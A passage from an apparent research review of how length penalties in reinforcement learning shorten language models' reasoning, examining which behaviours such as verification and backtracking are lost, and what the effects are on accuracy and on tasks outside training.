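If the whole difference between the two models came from longer reasoning, their published test scores can be used to estimate how small a per-token penalty would have to be for training to preserve that difference. The following estimate assumes a linear penalty on correct answers only and treats every response as having the average length. It does not describe DeepSeek's actual penalty.

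On the February HMMT problems, V3.2 had an accuracy of 0.925 and used 19,000 tokens, while Speciale had an accuracy of 0.992 and used 27,000. If λ is the reward lost per thousand tokens, their expected rewards are equal when:

0.925(1 − 19λ) = 0.992(1 − 27λ)

This gives λ ≈ 0.007. With any larger penalty, the shorter reasoning gets a higher reward, even though it solves fewer problems. On the seven tests scored in percent, the break-even penalty ranges from about 0.004 to 0.010 per thousand tokens.

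The worked examples for small models used a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, which would reduce the reward for a correct 20,000-token answer to zero. A developer that applies a linear penalty to reasoning this long therefore has to set a much smaller penalty per token.

DeepSeek-AI found that, despite the penalty, V3.2 often checked its own work redundantly during agent tasks. Some attempts exceeded the model's 128,000-token context window, which lowered its scores. The test environments were not part of its reinforcement learning, so the shorter style may not have fully carried over to them.

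### Training for different levels of effort

DeepSeek's next generation connects an effort setting to length penalties. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, each offering three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek-AI produced them as follows:

1. Train separate specialist models with GRPO, applying a different length penalty and a different maximum context for each mode.
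2. Let the final model write its own responses, and train it to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token.
3. Use different response formats to separate the modes. For Think Max, also add an instruction to the start of the prompt.

The second step, on-policy distillation, combines more than ten specialists into one model. It replaces the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek-AI used for V3.2. The final model therefore learns how long to reason from specialists trained with the length penalties, and the distillation step adds no length penalty.

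DeepSeek-AI instructs the model in Think Max mode to test its logic against every possible path and to write out each alternative it considered and rejected, in effect a request for more exploration and verification. It also gave the modes different context windows in its reasoning and knowledge tests: 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens. A difference in accuracy between the modes would reflect the combined effect of the penalties, the instruction and the context window.

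The design also keeps long reasoning available in a model that can answer briefly. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggested something similar but did not test it: tying short answers to a budget in the prompt. This design works at a much larger scale and uses modes instead of token budgets. Testing whether it works would require comparing Think Max with a model that had never learned the shorter modes.

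DeepSeek-AI also had to prevent an accidental preference for short responses. Its computing cluster can interrupt any training task, and restarting unfinished responses from the beginning would favor short ones because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. If the chance of an interruption were 1% per thousand tokens, a 2,000-token response would finish uninterrupted 98% of the time, but a 50,000-token response only about 61% of the time. DeepSeek-AI therefore saves each token as the model generates it and resumes the response from that point. Without this safeguard, training could shorten a model's reasoning even if its reward had no length term.

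### What an effort setting reveals about training

Users of other commercial models can also choose how much reasoning they want. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) describes four effort settings for OpenAI's GPT-5: minimal, low, medium and high. Anthropic offers an effort setting for Claude Opus 4.5, and the token savings mentioned earlier are its published figures for medium effort. The comparison in *DeepSeek-V3.2* shows that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro can score highly with relatively few tokens.

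These facts do not identify how the companies trained their models. A developer could create an effort setting in several ways:

- train with a different length penalty for each setting, as DeepSeek did for V4
- reward the model for following a token budget in the prompt, as NAVER did
- add an instruction to think more or less carefully, which is part of Think Max
- stop the reasoning at a limit while the model is writing, as in budget forcing

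The last two methods need no length penalty in training. An instruction alone may have little effect on a model that has not learned to follow it, as the tests of stated token budgets showed. But a model could learn to follow effort instructions by imitating examples of different lengths.

Low token use is equally ambiguous as evidence of a length penalty. A more capable model may find a solution sooner, or its developer may have trained it on concise examples. Software can also avoid repeated reasoning. DeepSeek-AI found that discarding a model's earlier reasoning during tool use forced it to work through the whole problem again at each tool call. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps that reasoning until the user sends a new message, and V4 keeps it for the whole conversation when tools are in use. These changes save tokens without penalizing length in the reward.

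*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers DeepSeek's most recent model, reports that accuracy and output length both rise steadily with the effort setting on reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek used separate length penalties for V4's modes, so it may well have used them again for this model. These results do not establish that, because a model that learned effort levels from examples alone could produce the same pattern.

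## Which reasoning behaviors become rarer?

A model that writes half as much will usually also check its work, explore alternatives and repeat itself about half as often. Raw counts of these behaviors before and after training with a length penalty therefore mainly reflect the shorter responses. They indicate a change in how the model reasons only if a behavior becomes rarer or more common relative to the length of the text.

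### Counts before and after training

Xiang and colleagues used their keyword search to count signs of seven behaviors in DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses to MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME problems, before and after training the model with ALP, their adaptive length penalty. After training, the responses were on average 49% as long as before.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts. The expected count is 49% of the original.

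| Behavior | Before | After | Expected from length alone | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 82.9 | 43.2 | 40.6 | +6% |
| Repetition | 269.3 | 125.9 | 132.0 | −5% |
| Conclusion | 36.6 | 17.0 | 17.9 | −5% |
| Problem setup | 17.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 | −6% |
| Planning | 24.0 | 10.8 | 11.8 | −8% |
| Backtracking | 34.9 | 13.3 | 17.1 | −22% |
| Verification | 7.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | −31% |

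Only verification and backtracking fell much faster than length. The other five behaviors stayed within 8% of what shorter responses alone would produce.

The 49% figure is uncertain. Weighting the average lengths in the paper's main results by the number of solutions per test gives about 53%. At 53%, verification falls by 36% per token, backtracking by 28%, planning by 15% and exploration by 1%. The length ratio affects every row equally, so their order stays the same.

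The counts support Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that training removed excessive verification, but not their description of planning as relatively preserved. Planning kept 45% of its original frequency, less than exploration (52%), repetition (47%), problem setup (46%) or conclusions (46%). They also conclude that training removed exploratory wandering. Exploration had the second-largest absolute drop because it was the second most common behavior to begin with.

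The drop in repeated phrases also doesn't show that training removed repetition in particular, because shortening a response reduces repeats even if the model's style stays the same. A repeat requires a phrase to occur in two places, and a response half as long has only about a quarter as many pairs of places. If repeats were scattered evenly, their number would therefore fall faster than the response's length. Repeats tend to occur close together, which weakens this effect.

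The comparison could understate how much verification fell. If the counts come from the main tests, the 4,096-token limit cut off the original model's longest responses, so the counts omit any checks it would have made near the end.

The comparison also lacks a model trained for the same number of steps without the penalty, so some of the changes in ALP's counts could come from other parts of the training. Arora and Zanette saw responses shorten even without a length penalty. In a later version of their paper, they trace this to the division by response length that Liu and colleagues criticized. When they removed that division, training without a penalty left the length unchanged.

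### The same model at two budgets

Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model L1 to follow a token budget in its prompt. They similarly compared how often common reasoning words appeared, relative to output length, in its 512-token and 4,096-token outputs. Because both sets of outputs came from the same trained model, the comparison shows how its reasoning varies with length but not how training changed it.

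Per word of output, terms for self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in the longer outputs. Those outputs were eight times as long, so they contained about sixteen times as many such terms. Most words associated with exploration became less frequent relative to length, with "alternatively" as the main exception. Words that mark conclusions became two to ten times as frequent, which Aggarwal and Welleck take as a sign of more thorough validation and completion. Some of that increase may come from the solution written after the reasoning, since L1 often gave only the final answer when its budget was small.

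Aggarwal and Welleck put self-correction and verification in one category, so the closest match in ALP's counts is the sum of verification and backtracking. That sum fell from 42.0 to 15.7, and its rate per token fell by 24%. Using the sum also avoids having to decide whether "wait" marks a check or a change of direction.

As a rough calculation, if the frequency of these words doubles when length rises eightfold, and changes by the same proportion with each doubling of length, it falls by about 21% when length is halved. ALP's figure of 24% is close to that, though it is 29% with the less favorable length ratio. Verification may therefore become rarer in short reasoning whatever the form of the length reward. The evidence is limited because both models started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, both experiments used mathematics, and the two word lists differ.

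How often L1 checks its work also depends on the token budget in the prompt, with checks rare at 512 tokens and much more common at 4,096. ALP gives the model no budget, so the model checks less by default.

### Why checking falls faster than exploration

One explanation is that a final check comes after the model has an answer, so the model can save those tokens by stopping there. Exploration mostly comes earlier, when the model doesn't yet know which approach will work. To save those tokens, it would have to choose the right approach sooner, which is harder to learn than stopping.

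The reward pushes in the same direction, because ALP's penalty is strongest on questions the model almost always solves, where checking can add little accuracy. On a hard question, exploration may determine whether the model gets any reward. Neither study tests this explanation directly, for example by recording where in a response each behavior occurs.

A change in the mix of text could also explain part of the pattern. ALP shortened responses far more on MATH-500 than on the two harder tests, so MATH-500's share of all tokens fell from about 27% before training to 14% afterward. If the model had used 20 exploration words per thousand tokens on MATH-500 and 30 on the other two tests, both before and after training, this shift alone would have raised the overall rate by about 5%, nearly all of the 6% increase in the table.

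The same shift could explain less of the fall in verification. Even if checks were three times as frequent on MATH-500 as on the harder tests, the shift would lower the overall rate by only 17%. The published counts combine all three tests, so they can't be used to determine how much of each change comes from the mix.

### What the rate of "wait" shows

"Wait" is the most familiar sign that a model is reconsidering its work. Xiang and colleagues report that, in their analysis of MATH-500, training cut the word's frequency by about half, while the frequency of other important reasoning words changed little. They do not specify whether they measured frequency per response or per token.

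Counting per response gives a very different result from counting per token, because ALP cut DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses on that test to 28% of their original length. If "wait" appeared half as often per response, it would appear 80% more often per token. The counts are more likely per token, because counts per response would have fallen for the other words too.

Even a rate per token can be misleading when researchers compare only responses of similar length. In an invented example, a model answers one easy and one hard question before and after training with a length penalty.

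| | Easy question | Hard question | Rate over both | Rate in responses under 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 "wait" in 500 tokens | 40 in 4,000 tokens | 9.1 per thousand | 2 per thousand |
| After | None in 200 tokens | 5 in 800 tokens | 5 per thousand | 5 per thousand |

After training, the model uses "wait" less often on each question and overall. Among short responses, however, the rate rises from 2 to 5 per thousand tokens. Only the easy question had a short response before training, but now the hard question has one too, and the model still uses "wait" more often on the hard question.

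This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined or divided differently. Matching responses by length to control for its effect can mean comparing easy questions before training with harder ones afterward. Comparing responses to the same questions avoids this problem.

How often a model writes "wait" also depends on how many mistakes it makes. Kou and colleagues planted errors in partial solutions and found that a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "wait" much more often after a faulty partial solution than after a correct one. A model that makes fewer errors on easy questions will therefore use the word less, even if it is just as likely to correct an error when it makes one.

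### What a keyword search misses

Arora and Zanette print a 7-billion-parameter model's full response when asked what 1 plus 1 is, before it was trained with their length penalty. The response is short enough to read and compare with a keyword search. The table gives the results of searching it for the words on Xiang and colleagues' lists.

| Behavior | Words found | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
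| Verification | "check," "confirms," "confirm" | At least a dozen further demonstrations that the answer is 2 |
| Backtracking | "wait" twice, "hmm" twice, "hold on" | No error corrected and no change of answer |
| Exploration | "try," "suppose," "considering" | Many different ways of reaching the same answer |
| Planning | "first," "then" three times | No plan |

The search finds at most three checks, but the model confirms its answer in twelve ways, including with blocks, a number line, a line of Python code and the axioms of arithmetic. It usually introduces them with phrases such as "another way", which are not on the list. A response can therefore contain far more checking than the count suggests. A length penalty can also change the count without changing the checking, if it changes the phrases that introduce a check.

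Backtracking, by contrast, is overcounted, since none of the five matches leads to a different answer. One "wait" introduces the blocks and the other introduces Python, so both begin another check of the same answer. If this is common, part of the fall in ALP's backtracking count was a fall in verification.

Planning words are just as unreliable. This response uses "then" to list raised fingers and tally marks one after another, and also to introduce the consequence of an "if" clause. After training with a strong penalty, the model's reasoning is three sentences long, and two of them begin with "Next" and "Finally". Its rate of planning words rises sharply, though adding 1 and 1 takes hardly any planning in either response.

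The word lists also overlap. "Alternatively" counts as both exploration and backtracking, and "Let me double-check" contains a phrase from the problem-setup list and one from the verification list. The published lists don't show whether the search matched only whole words. If it also matched parts of words, "geometry" and "symmetry" would count as exploration because they end in "try", and "geometry" occurs twice in the response about 1 plus 1.

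Some of these errors cancel out when the same search is run on responses from before and after training. If the search misses half of all checks in both sets, the percentage change is still correct. The errors matter when training changes a model's wording as well as its behavior. A length penalty rewards dropping introductory words such as "hmm" and "wait", even when the model keeps the step that follows.

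### Counting changes of answer

A more direct way to measure backtracking is to track the answer the model favors as it reasons. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for models that reason through internal numerical states instead of written text, where a keyword search is impossible. It counts a backtracking event when three conditions hold:

1. The model ranks the same answer first for at least three consecutive steps.
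2. It later ranks a different answer first for at least three consecutive steps.
3. That second answer is its final one.

Requiring three steps excludes brief fluctuations. On multiple-choice questions, one version of the model backtracked at least once in 32% of cases. In 72% of backtracking events, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. It ended on the correct answer in 52% of these events.

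The experiment did not involve a length penalty, but researchers could apply its definition of backtracking to written reasoning. Guan and colleagues have already cut chains of thought at successive points and had the model answer from each one. Doing this before and after training with a length penalty would show whether the model changes its answer less often or only writes "wait" less often. In the response about 1 plus 1, the stated answer stays at 2 throughout, so there would be no backtracking events under this definition, although the keyword search finds five.

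The method would miss other kinds of backtracking. A model may try a substitution, find that it doesn't help and return to the original equation before it favors any answer. It may also reject a faulty argument and reach the same answer by a sound one. To recognize these cases, a person or another model has to read the reasoning and label each step.

A keyword search can also miss verification when a model checks its answer by solving the problem again. Chen and colleagues used a model to divide responses into separate solutions, which would catch many of these repetitions. Counting the solutions after the first correct one, before and after training, would measure lost checking better than counting the word "check".

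### Digressions

Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Aggarwal and Welleck count digressions separately, so their results do not show whether a length penalty removes irrelevant reasoning faster or more slowly than useful reasoning. Subtracting the other behaviors from the total length would not isolate digressions, because the categories overlap and are measured in phrases rather than tokens.

Before training, the model's response about 1 plus 1 brings up binary numbers, Boolean algebra and groups with unusual operations, then describes each as a different topic, not applicable or beyond the scope of the question. It also mentions Euclid and the associative property of addition. The response after training contains none of these digressions and none of the repeated checks. A single easy question can't show whether the digressions or the checks would disappear first under a weaker penalty.

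Measuring digressions would require judging relevance, and some passages serve two purposes. When the model works out what Python would return for 1 + 1, it moves away from the arithmetic question, but the result also confirms the answer. One reader could label the passage a digression and another a check, and that choice affects which behavior appears to become rarer.

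## Was the lost reasoning waste or useful work?

Length penalties make models check their work and backtrack less often. Whether that matters depends on how often the lost text would have corrected a wrong answer, and counting these behaviors doesn't measure that.

### Short and long attempts at the same question

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the best-known case that much long reasoning is waste. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each question from four open reasoning models, using 90 competition mathematics problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. For each question, they compared the shortest response, the longest and a random one. They excluded responses that were unfinished at 32,768 tokens, because many were stuck in loops. The table gives accuracy and average thinking tokens on the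 mathematics problems.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4%, 7,083 | 47.7%, 12,270 | 28.9%, 19,098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0%, 5,791 | 55.5%, 11,218 | 37.8%, 19,233 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1%, 10,109 | 68.9%, 14,685 | 56.7%, 21,867 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3%, 12,750 | 78.2%, 18,954 | 58.9%, 24,615 |

The shortest response beat the longest by 14 to 35 percentage points. Its lead over a random response was smaller, and for QwQ-32B was two problems out of 90.

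Each comparison stays within one question, so the question's difficulty can't explain the gap. Across questions, however, harder problems take longer responses. When Hassid and colleagues sorted the problems by how often a model solved them, the hardest third took up to about three times as many tokens as the easiest. If all the questions are pooled, long responses will therefore often be wrong even if length does no harm.

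An accuracy gap between short and long responses to the same question doesn't show that extra reasoning causes errors. Suppose a model finds a good approach in 60% of attempts and finishes correctly in 5,000 tokens. In the rest, it starts badly, searches for 15,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time. Its short responses are more accurate, but stopping every attempt at 5,000 tokens would lower its overall accuracy from 76% to 60%. In this example, the model reasons longer because it started badly, and the extra reasoning sometimes helps.

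The backtracking results have a similar weakness. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "but", and found that every model used fewer of them in correct responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of these words in correct mathematics responses and 352 in wrong ones. Much of that difference comes from response length, so they also compared responses of similar length. In responses of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the same model averaged 88 when correct and 166 when wrong.

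However, comparing responses of similar length doesn't control for question difficulty, and the wrong responses in each length range probably came from harder questions. The pattern also did not hold for the largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. On mathematics, its correct responses contained more of these words than its wrong ones in six of the seven length ranges.

Training on short responses comes closer to testing causation. Hassid and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate QwQ-32B's solutions to 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten solutions to each question. The model trained on the shortest solutions averaged 57.9% on the mathematics problems, against 56.3% with random solutions and 56.0% with the longest, and used 6% fewer tokens than the model trained on random ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the shortest solutions gave 18.0% and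 random ones 18.2%. Training on shorter solutions did no clear harm, but any gains were much smaller than those in the table. The shortest solutions may also have been correct more often, since Hassid and colleagues describe choosing them by length alone.

### How often does a check change the answer?

In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues studied what models write after first stating an answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and used another model to find every candidate answer in each response. In over 90% of cases, the next candidate was the same as the previous one or equally correct. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

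Reasoning after the first candidate answer produces a small but real gain in accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, and it used 49% fewer tokens. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 65.0%, with 23% fewer tokens. Some of the loss may have occurred because the small model that detected the answers stopped the reasoning too soon.

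Given these figures, with a linear penalty on correct answers only, stopping at the first answer and continuing past it earn the same reward at about 0.01 per thousand tokens on both tests. At the rate of 0.05 per thousand used in the earlier examples, training would favor stopping at the first answer, even on AIME 2025, where doing so lowers accuracy by nearly six points.

Models also check their work before giving any final answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to separate "rechecks", which test an intermediate result, from "rethinks", which change the approach. Rechecks made up 40 to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps, and about 85 to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

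A check can be worth its tokens even if it usually finds no error. Under the same length penalty, the 300-token check in the earlier example had to add only about one percentage point of accuracy to justify its length. If 5% of checks found an error, and each error would otherwise have made the answer wrong, checking would add five points. The true gain is lower, because the model may have caught some of those errors later anyway, and others may not have affected the answer.

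Long and colleagues tried to remove only the rechecks that were unlikely to help. Whenever the model began a recheck, their software looked up similar rechecks from earlier responses. If those had rarely found an error, it inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so many rechecks were unnecessary. The software left rethinks alone, whereas a penalty on every token discourages both rechecks and rethinks.

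Reasoning that doesn't change the answer in its own response can also be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues trained two models to imitate solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Training on six candidates gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on one. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. They suggest that the extra passages showed the models more ways of solving each problem.

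### How much does each step add?

SWAP, the step-by-step penalty from *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, depends on a measure of value within the reasoning itself. After each step, it calculates how likely the model would be to write the known correct answer, a*, if it answered at that point:

ℓ_k = log p(a* | question, steps 1 to k) / (number of tokens in a*)

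The progress of step *k* is the amount by which ℓ_k exceeds the highest earlier value, including the value before any reasoning. If it doesn't exceed that value, the progress is zero.

Suppose the answer is a single token and its probability starts at 10%. It stays there after the first step, rises to 50% after the second, falls to 30% after the third and returns to 50% after the fourth. Only the second step makes progress, measured as log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61. The fourth gets no credit because it only returns the probability to a level it had already reached. This rule stops a model from earning credit by repeatedly raising and settling the same doubt.

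By this measure, most steps contributed little or nothing, and only 4% had a gain above 0.5. Longer responses had a smaller share of high-gain steps. SWAP shortened responses while average accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that at least some of the low-gain steps were unnecessary.

A step can be useful even if it scores low. When a model tries an approach that fails, the correct answer may not become more likely until the model finds a better approach, so the failed attempt can score zero even though it ruled something out. The fourth step in the example might have corrected a real mistake in the third. SWAP partly allows for such repairs because it compares each step with the one just before it when dividing the penalty.

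### CountDown and Sudoku

Search involves many steps that lead nowhere, and whether a model should write them all out depends on the task. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of searching on two games. In its version of CountDown, the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In Sudoku, the player fills a grid so that no digit repeats in any row, column or marked square.

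The experiment compared two small models for each game, trained from scratch, with 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku. The backtracking model learned from full records of a search program, including its dead ends and returns, while the direct model learned only from correct solutions. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search. The direct model made many separate attempts and succeeded if a checking program found any of them correct. With equal computation, the direct model did better on CountDown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku.

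The games differ most in depth. A CountDown solution takes three operations, so a fresh attempt takes little work. The Sudoku boards had about 20 of 81 cells filled in, which left 50 to 60 to solve. If a puzzle requires ten guesses with two options each, a fresh attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. A player who notices each wrong guess at once and takes it back needs at most 20 guesses. With only three such guesses, a fresh attempt has a 1 in 8 chance, so starting over is much less of a handicap.

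Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the depth of the problems. Joining two CountDown problems into one shrank the direct model's lead and in some cases reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells shrank the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, though the results at 17 million were unclear.

The quality of the training examples also mattered. The search program solved only 57% of the CountDown problems, compared with 98% of the Sudoku boards, and the CountDown model copied its inefficiencies. Leaving the last step out of each search path raised the number of test problems solved from 102 to 124 out of 200, so some of the written search was waste, even for a model that relied on searching. Reinforcement learning then raised the original backtracking model's score to nearly 70%, well above the search program's 57%.

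The CountDown results don't show that a single response is better without backtracking. The direct model had many attempts and a program to identify correct answers, and a length penalty provides neither. When a user asks one question and gets one answer, the model can search only within that response.

### Losses on harder and unfamiliar problems

Length penalties often lower accuracy on hard problems, so in those cases they remove more than waste. The SWAP paper also compared 7-billion-parameter versions of L1, the model trained to follow a token budget, with the model they started from.

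| Test | Before | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.0%, 3,743 tokens | 91.9%, 2,186 tokens | 92.0%, 2,134 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 52.3%, 10,579 tokens | 43.5%, 4,026 tokens | 44.5%, 4,139 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 37.5%, 11,076 tokens | 28.7%, 4,042 tokens | 31.4%, 4,093 tokens |

The models lost about one point on MATH-500 and six to nine points on the AIME problems, where the cut in length was also larger.

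*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked such accuracy losses through training under two penalty designs. Early on, shorter responses were more often correct, so the length penalty and the correctness reward tended to favor the same responses. This alignment weakened as training continued. A larger penalty coefficient made both response length and accuracy fall faster, and accuracy also dropped on competition problems outside the training set. The paper attributes this pattern to the penalty removing redundant text first and then reasoning the model needs.

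*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) provides an extreme case. It penalized a 1-billion-parameter model 0.005 per token, a hundred times the penalty in the earlier examples. After 50 training steps, the model's already short responses to GSM8K problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. On GSM-Hard, which was outside the training distribution, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%, a larger relative drop. The training still worked as designed. By the paper's formula, the average reward on GSM8K rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because shortening the responses reduced the length penalty by more than the reward lost to wrong answers.

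Models trained to imitate shortened reasoning show a similar limit. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), accuracy stayed within 90% of the original over a wide range of compression and then collapsed. Accuracy was more fragile in mathematics than in general subjects.

Training a model to reason briefly does not always lower its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason briefly on mathematics, and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 16.0% to 25.4%. But random guessing would score about 25%. The original model probably scored lower than that because it failed to finish or give a usable answer, and shorter reasoning may have fixed this without making the model better at science. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose, from 38.8% to 44.2%.

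Accuracy on reasoning tests can also miss losses in other abilities. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that models with compressed reasoning often became worse at refusing harmful requests, resisting hallucination or working across languages. One variant that accounted for these abilities cut reasoning length by 19.3% with much smaller losses.

### Charging only after the first correct answer

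A more selective penalty would spare the search for an answer and charge only for what follows it. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, use this reward for correct responses:

R = correctness reward − λ(L − L_first)/L

Here L is the length of the response, L_first is the length up to the first appearance of the correct answer, and λ is 1. If a 2,000-token response first reaches the correct answer at token 1,200, the penalty is 0.4. If it instead gives a wrong answer at token 1,200, corrects it at 1,900 and stops at 2,000, the penalty is only 0.05. The penalty does not apply to wrong responses.

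Rakotonirina and colleagues trained several models on 13,000 mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated either their own shortest correct solutions or solutions without the usual closing summary. According to the abstract, responses across seven tests, including science, programming and long documents, were 28% shorter for 8-billion-parameter models and 40% shorter for 32-billion-parameter ones, while accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points. In the detailed results for the version without summaries, the losses were 1.2 and 2.6 points. Part of the saving has little to do with checks, since dropping the summary alone cut the 8-billion-parameter model's responses by 10% without reducing accuracy.

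The method needs a known answer because the training program matches text against it to find where the response first reaches that answer. Essays, plans and open research questions have no reference answer, and Rakotonirina and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be applied to them. Text matching also can't distinguish a derived answer from a lucky guess. If the model correctly guesses "perhaps it is 116" before working the problem out, the method penalizes the reasoning that follows.

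The model doesn't have the reference answer in training or in use, so it can't limit its checks to those that will find an error. It has to learn when errors are likely. Suppose its first answer takes 2,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time, and a check would take another 300. When the first answer is right, the check adds a penalty of 300/2,300, or 0.13. Training will therefore favor the check only if it adds more than 7.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with one point under the earlier per-token penalty. On questions the model solves 95% of the time, the threshold is 12.4 points, but accuracy can rise by at most five.

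As expected, training reduced checking. On one AIME problem, the original 8-billion-parameter model verified its correct answer seven times, while one trained version didn't verify it at all. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that trained models made fewer checks of their answers using a second method. They regard these as sanity checks rather than mere repetition, and warn that losing them may affect performance.

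### Two checks under the same price

The break-even rule derived earlier shows which checks a simple per-token penalty would remove. The table compares two 300-token checks, one that catches 3% of the errors a model would otherwise make and one that catches 0.1%. Neither introduces new errors. As before, the response has 2,000 other tokens, and only correct answers are penalized, at 0.00005 per token. Gains are in percentage points.

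| Success rate without the check | Gain needed | Gain from catching 3% of errors | Gain from catching 0.1% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 1.02 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 0.15 | 0.005 |

Training keeps the 3% check only on questions the model solves less than about 64% of the time, and the 0.1% check only on questions it solves less than about 6% of the time. Training on mostly easy problems would remove both, even though both make the model more accurate.

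Whether that is a good outcome depends on how much harm an error does. At this length penalty, the reward for one correct answer equals the penalty on 20,000 tokens. Suppose people ask the finished model a million questions, and it would get 95% of them right without either check. The 3% check would catch 1,500 errors at 200,000 tokens each, and the 0.1% check would catch 50 at six million tokens each. Few people would spend that many tokens to correct a homework answer. For a drug dose or a change to a bank's software, 200,000 tokens could be worth spending, but the training reward gives every error the same value.

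How often a check finds an error can also change between training and deployment. A check that finds almost nothing on familiar competition problems may find far more when the questions are unfamiliar or the user's data contain mistakes. Penalizing length only on problems the model has mastered doesn't confine the effect to those problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) used such a rule and found that brevity learned in one domain spread to other domains and to tool use. A length penalty thus tends to remove reasoning whose benefit on the training tasks was smaller than the penalty, and some of that reasoning may be useful in deployment.

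## What changes outside the trained tasks?

Researchers usually apply length penalties while training on mathematics, but people then use the model for other work. Training did not measure what the shorter reasoning leaves out there. The penalty could affect accuracy in other subjects, how fully the model follows instructions, and how much its chain of thought reveals about the source of an answer.

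### Accuracy on other kinds of reasoning

In a later version of their paper, Arora and Zanette tested their models on two sets of questions outside mathematics. CommonSenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and Logical Deduction asks for the order of several objects, given a few clues. They trained each model only on mathematics, three times at each penalty strength α, and averaged the results.

| Model and setting | CommonSenseQA | Logical Deduction |
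|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 67.0%, 727 tokens | 82.6%, 3,905 tokens |
| 7B, α = 0 | 66.2%, 623 tokens | 82.2%, 3,411 tokens |
| 7B, α = 0.2 | 66.4%, 464 tokens | 80.3%, 2,023 tokens |
| 7B, α = 0.4 | 65.3%, 415 tokens | 77.7%, 1,627 tokens |
| 1.5B, before training | 47.7%, 1,172 tokens | 45.0%, 9,246 tokens |
| 1.5B, α = 0 | 46.7%, 671 tokens | 39.0%, 6,212 tokens |
| 1.5B, α = 0.2 | 46.0%, 682 tokens | 31.4%, 2,715 tokens |
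| 1.5B, α = 0.4 | 44.5%, 273 tokens | 24.1%, 1,326 tokens |

Both models lost little accuracy on everyday knowledge, which depends more on recall than on long reasoning. At the strongest penalty, the smaller model lost nearly half its accuracy on Logical Deduction, which it was not trained on, but only about 8 percentage points on MATH500. The larger model lost more on MATH500 (9 points) than on Logical Deduction (5 points).

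Training without a penalty also lowered the smaller model's average on Logical Deduction by 6 points. But the three runs at that setting had a spread of about 9 points around their average, so chance could explain the drop. Comparing two single training runs can therefore mislead, especially on tasks far from the training data.

### A search for side effects

In 2026, Luc Feron and brikdavies looked for side effects across a wider range of tasks. *RL Length Penalty Checkpoints*, released by brikdavies, contains the trained models and notes on the runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's mathematics problems. They copied the reward, which applies the length penalty only to correct answers, and left out the division by the standard deviation. Each main run lasted 100 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. They also tested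 versions of a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that Arora and Zanette had already trained.

Runs with α = 0 served as controls. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not fall noticeably during training, but the researchers sampled only one answer per problem at each checkpoint, so the test could have missed a drop of several points.

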